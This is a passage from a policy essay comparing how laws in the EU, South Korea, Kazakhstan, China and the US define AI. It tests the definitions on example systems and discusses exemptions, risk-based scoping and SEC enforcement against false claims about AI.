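| Frontier model | Caught: "neural networks" | Unclear: "system" | Not caught: "system" | Not caught: "simplified output" | Caught: "learning, reasoning" | Unclear: "system" | Caught: "models" | Caught: 10^26 |

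Only ten of the 56 cells are unclear, and seven of those are for the calculator, the credit score and the chess program. These three are on the list because people argue about them, so a random selection of products sold as AI would produce fewer unclear cells. Every definition gives a clear answer for face recognition and the munition.

The Chinese measures and SB 53 leave no unclear cases because each covers a particular kind of model. As a result, neither covers the face-recognition system, which can get the wrong person arrested. The calculator is the only system that no definition clearly covers, though an error in it could leave a family unable to pay its rent.

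The EU and the Council of Europe define AI in nearly the same words, yet the credit score is classified differently under each definition. Nothing in the two texts explains the difference, but the European Commission's guidelines include a confusing passage about logistic regression, and the Council of Europe's convention has no such passage.

A single expert can also apply "infers" inconsistently. Margaret Mitchell, a machine learning researcher who wrote the handbook's entry on the revised OECD text, complains that the text covers traditional weather forecasting, which calculates the weather from the laws of physics, but leaves out Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Kasparov, because Deep Blue does not infer. Both programs compute an answer from an input by methods that people wrote, so if the forecast infers, Deep Blue does too.

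When it is unclear whether a legal definition covers a system, the European Commission offers an interpretation. American agencies have had less room to do so since 2024, when the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision ended the practice of courts deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Nicholas Garcia, one of the handbook's editors, concludes that Congress now has to get its definitions right in the text of the law.

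### Human likeness and inference

South Korea and Kazakhstan define AI by comparison with people, while the EU defines it by inference, so their definitions classify the chess program differently. Under the human-likeness wording, the program is AI however it works, because choosing a good move takes reasoning when a person does it. The EU's wording, as the Commission reads it, depends on where a system's method came from, so the program is ordinary software because people wrote its method.

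The two approaches give the same answer whenever a program learned to do something that people do by thinking, and they can part company elsewhere:

| | People wrote the rules | The software learned the rules |
|---|---|---|
| People do the task by thinking | Chess program, benefits calculator: human likeness only | Face recognition, credit score: both |
| Nobody can do the task by thinking alone | Weather simulation: neither | Protein-structure predictor: inference only |

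The classifications in the bottom row are less certain than those in the top row. No chemist can picture a folded protein from its list of amino acids, but a Korean lawyer could still argue that predicting its shape is "reasoning". The guidelines also make the credit score's classification in the EU less certain than the table suggests.

Definitions based on human likeness also have trouble excluding simple systems. Kazakhstan's law *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines AI as the ability to imitate human cognitive functions with results "comparable to or superior to" those of human intellectual activity. A pocket calculator does this for mental arithmetic. The lawyer Yekaterina Khamidullina thinks that the definition, though broad, still distinguishes AI from other digital systems. It does so only in combination with other parts of the law, which require an AI system to run on an AI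 model, and an AI model to be able to adapt to changing conditions and learn from experience.

That requirement excludes the pocket calculator and the chess program. Read strictly, it also excludes many neural networks, since companies usually fix a network's parameters after training and before using it. A face-recognition system, for example, does not improve with use unless somebody retrains it. The Kazakh law also describes AI models as performing "specialized tasks", which is an odd description of a frontier model. A state body approves the criteria for which systems count as AI, so officials can fix these problems without a new law, but they can also change which systems are covered in ways the legislature never discussed.

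Luccioni and LaCroix group South Korea with Kazakhstan, and say that the EU and the United States emphasise autonomy instead. The grouping is only partly right for South Korea. Its definition of "AI" depends on human abilities, but the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* describes the "AI system" as the main subject of regulation, and an AI system must also infer. The American 2020 Act does not mention autonomy.

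South Korea therefore applies both tests, but its inference test seems easier to pass than the EU's. In the translation, a system infers "results", whereas the EU's definition requires it to infer "how to generate outputs", so working out an answer from an input may be enough in South Korea. The chess program does this, and the calculator arguably does too, if applying fixed rules to a claimant's circumstances counts as judgment.

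*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, proposes a narrower definition that would limit "AI system" to machine learning systems based on "parameters unknown to the provider or user", so that the Act covered only systems that create new problems for regulators. The calculator and the chess program would clearly be excluded. Whether the credit score counted as AI would depend on who built it. A bank that fits its own regression knows every weight, but a bank that buys scores from an agency with a secret formula does not, so the same regression would be AI at one bank and ordinary software at the other. The phrase also fits neural networks badly, because their developers have every parameter on file but nobody knows what most of the parameters do.

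### Models and systems

The frontier model is the most powerful item on the list, but on its own it falls under the EU's separate chapter on general-purpose models, not the definition of an AI system. The definitions in the 2020 Act and the convention also refer to systems, and neither text has a chapter on models, so it is unclear whether they cover a model on its own.

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* proposes a clear distinction between models and systems for neural networks. The model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture, which is how the calculations are arranged. The system is the model plus all other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The paper found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model", which suggests that drafters have given much more thought to products than to the models inside them.

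The line between a model and the system built on it affects who is responsible. In China's AlienChat case, a court convicted the developers of a chatbot app of producing obscene material. It held them responsible, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components they had added brought out the behaviour. Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, used the same distinction to argue that its algorithm was a neutral model, separate from its database of faces. It has kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, mainly because privacy laws differ.

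SB 53 places duties on the company that trained the model behind the airline's chatbot, and none on the airline. This suits the danger the law addresses, because the airline cannot test whether the model could help somebody build a weapon. But the law does not help a passenger who gets a wrong answer about a refund.

### Exemptions

Six of the eight definitions cover the loitering munition, but none of the six laws puts safety duties on it:

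- The EU's Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.
- South Korea exempts systems that serve only defence or security and that a presidential decree designates, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*.
- The Council of Europe's convention leaves out national defence.
- The moratorium would have blocked state laws, and states do not regulate munitions.
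- Section 238(g) and the 2020 Act organise the government's own AI work and set no safety standard for weapons.

In the United States, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons governs such a weapon whether or not it is AI. South Korea may fill its gap with a separate law on defence AI, which 33 lawmakers from the ruling party and the largest opposition party proposed in January 2026, according to MLex's *Law to govern AI in defense sector proposed in South Korea* (2026).

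The EU's exemption depends on the word "exclusively". If the munition's maker also sells the same recognition software to a city for counting lorries, the Act covers the civilian version, though it would impose few duties on that use.

China's measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train a frontier model and use it internally for a year without having any obligations under the measures. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to assess the catastrophic risks created by internal use. The laws differ because Chinese officials were mainly worried about what chatbots would tell the public, while California's legislators were mainly worried about what a model could do.

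### Naming the risk instead

Jonas Schuett argues in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* that legislators should not use the term AI to set the scope of a law. He proposes six tests for a legal definition, derived partly from European principles of proportionality and legal certainty and from the American rule against vague statutes. A definition should cover everything that needs regulation and nothing else. It should also be precise, understandable, easy to apply and flexible enough to accommodate technical change.

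He finds that definitions of AI fail the first three tests and clearly pass only the last. He would instead define a law's scope by the causes of the risk, which he sorts into technical approaches, applications and capabilities. He recommends combining these, for example in a law on "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning".

Schuett's proposal is more precise than the term "AI", since everyone can tell whether the police are matching faces. But he concedes that none of his three categories covers everything the law should cover, and combining them makes this worse because each added condition can only narrow the law. His example would be a better law without the supervised learning condition. Supervised learning needs labelled examples, so if a vendor trained its network on unlabelled photographs, the law would not cover the system, even though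 a wrongful arrest would do the same harm.

The credit score shows a similar weakness. Schuett criticises the EU's 2021 proposal for treating all listed techniques alike, arguing that a recruiting system built on a simple statistical approach would be less risky than one built on supervised learning. But logistic regression is both a simple statistical approach and a form of supervised learning, so a law that separated the two would reproduce the argument that European banks and regulators are having now.

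Capabilities are even harder to define. Schuett suggests regulating "recursive self-improvement" in future machines with general intelligence, and defines it as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". Representative Casar's proposed "skinny bill" needs a definition of this term, but Schuett's is too broad. Under it, the bill would cover Pluribus, a poker program that improved by playing against itself.

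Of the three categories, only applications pass Schuett's test of not covering too much, and most of the workable laws in the table depend on them. Schuett thought the 2021 proposal already worked this way in practice. He called the term AI in it an "empty shell" whose substance was in two annexes, one listing techniques and the other listing high-risk uses. The list of techniques is now gone, so the definition itself has to settle part of what counts as AI, mostly through the word "infers".

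### Laws that never mention AI

In the closing chapter of the handbook by Adams and colleagues, Garcia argues that a law prompted by AI sometimes should not mention AI at all. Discrimination, unsafe products and deception are older than AI, and a law aimed at the conduct does not go out of date when the technique changes. He points to early American telecommunications law, which assumed voice calls over dedicated circuits and so made data networks hard to classify. He also notes that drafters who define AI tend to rely on companion terms such as "high-risk system" or "consequential decision", which may sometimes be enough on their own.

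The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has used securities law against false claims about AI. In March 2024 it settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a combined $400,000. Delphia had said that it used machine learning on its clients' data to choose investments, but the SEC found that it did not. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and could not support the claim.

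In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about its voice system for drive-through restaurants. The company had said the system removed the need for staff to take orders, but people had to step in on the vast majority of orders. Three months later, federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. He had raised more than $42 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors say that the automation rate was effectively zero and that contractors in the Philippines did the work by hand.

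The rules in these cases come from statutes passed in 1933, 1934 and 1940, none of which defines AI. Nobody had to decide what counts as AI, because the question was whether the company had what it described. Courts have handled chatbots the same way. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

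These cases are easy, though, because the companies accused of false claims either lacked the technology or relied on people to do its work. A company that sells a logistic regression as "AI-powered" is much harder to pursue. Textbooks count regression as machine learning, so the claim is arguably true, even if investors expected something more advanced. The European startups that MMC Ventures examined probably include many such companies, and securities law would reach few of them. A legal definition of AI wouldn't help much either, because most of the definitions in the table also cover logistic regression.

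Securities law also acts after someone makes a false statement. For the frontier model, legislators want developers to publish safety plans and report incidents before a disaster, and such a law has to say which companies it covers. General terms do not work well here. For example, a duty on anyone who supplies information useful for making a chemical weapon would cover chemistry textbooks. Garcia accepts that definitions are sometimes unavoidable, and they seem to be here.

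The credit score falls in between. Discrimination law already applies to it, but applicants can't easily complain if they don't know that the lender used a formula to refuse the loan. A law can require lenders to tell applicants about an "automated decision" without mentioning AI.

### Whether policy aimed at AI must fail

Luccioni and LaCroix claim that policy aimed at AI must fail if AI is not a unified class of technologies. The table shows that the class is not unified, but whether a particular law fails depends on the consequences it attaches to being classified as AI.

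South Korea's Act requires very little for most of the systems. It covers the chess program but requires almost nothing of its publisher, because the heavier duties apply only to "high-impact" AI. Draft guidelines set out a two-step test for high-impact AI, according to Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025), a law firm's newsletter. The system must be used in one of ten listed areas and have a serious enough impact there. The credit score is in a listed area, since the Act names loan assessments, and so is face recognition in criminal investigations. The airline must tell customers that they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The frontier model is subject to safety duties if its training passes 10^26 operations, at least in the 2025 draft. The maximum fine is about $21,000.

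The broad definition does not harm the chess publisher, and a narrower one could do some harm to a loan applicant. The choice of definition matters most for the benefits calculator, because decisions about who qualifies for public services are on the list. The Act requires the agency to have a risk plan, human oversight and a way of explaining results only if the calculator counts as AI.

Kazakhstan's law fits the prediction of failure better. It also sorts systems by risk, but it requires the owner of any AI system to manage the system's risks and update the list of them at least once a year. A company that sells a chess program that learns from its opponents would have to review the program's risks every year. That would waste effort but do no serious harm, and the same duty suits the face-recognition system well.

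Luccioni and LaCroix's example of a failed law, Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, suggests a cause other than a vague definition of AI. Critics complained that the act, which never passed, did not define the "high-impact systems" it was meant to govern and left that to later regulations. That definition would have determined who had duties, and a sharper definition of AI would not have supplied it.

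Luccioni and LaCroix also cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, as proof that law can keep up with a changing subject. Its parties received regular scientific assessments and amended the treaty as knowledge improved. Regular review would help with compute thresholds and lists of high-risk uses. But it would not settle whether a benefits calculator infers, because no test can establish that in the way a laboratory can establish whether a gas is one of the chemicals the treaty controls.

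A broad definition is riskier when being classed as AI brings money. South Korea's Act, as amended in January 2026, has an article on "support for expenses of using AI products and AI services" (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). According to Asia Business Daily, an industry association decides which products use AI for the purposes of this support, with help from a second association, and the ministry can add others. The Act also directs public bodies to give AI products priority when they buy.

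An association of AI companies has little reason to turn applicants away. Its approval would help a firm that sells benefits calculators when the firm bids for a government contract. The firm would also benefit if the ministry decided that the calculator was not AI and therefore not high-impact. The association and the ministry could each defend their answer, because the Act's definition doesn't make clear whether the calculator is AI.
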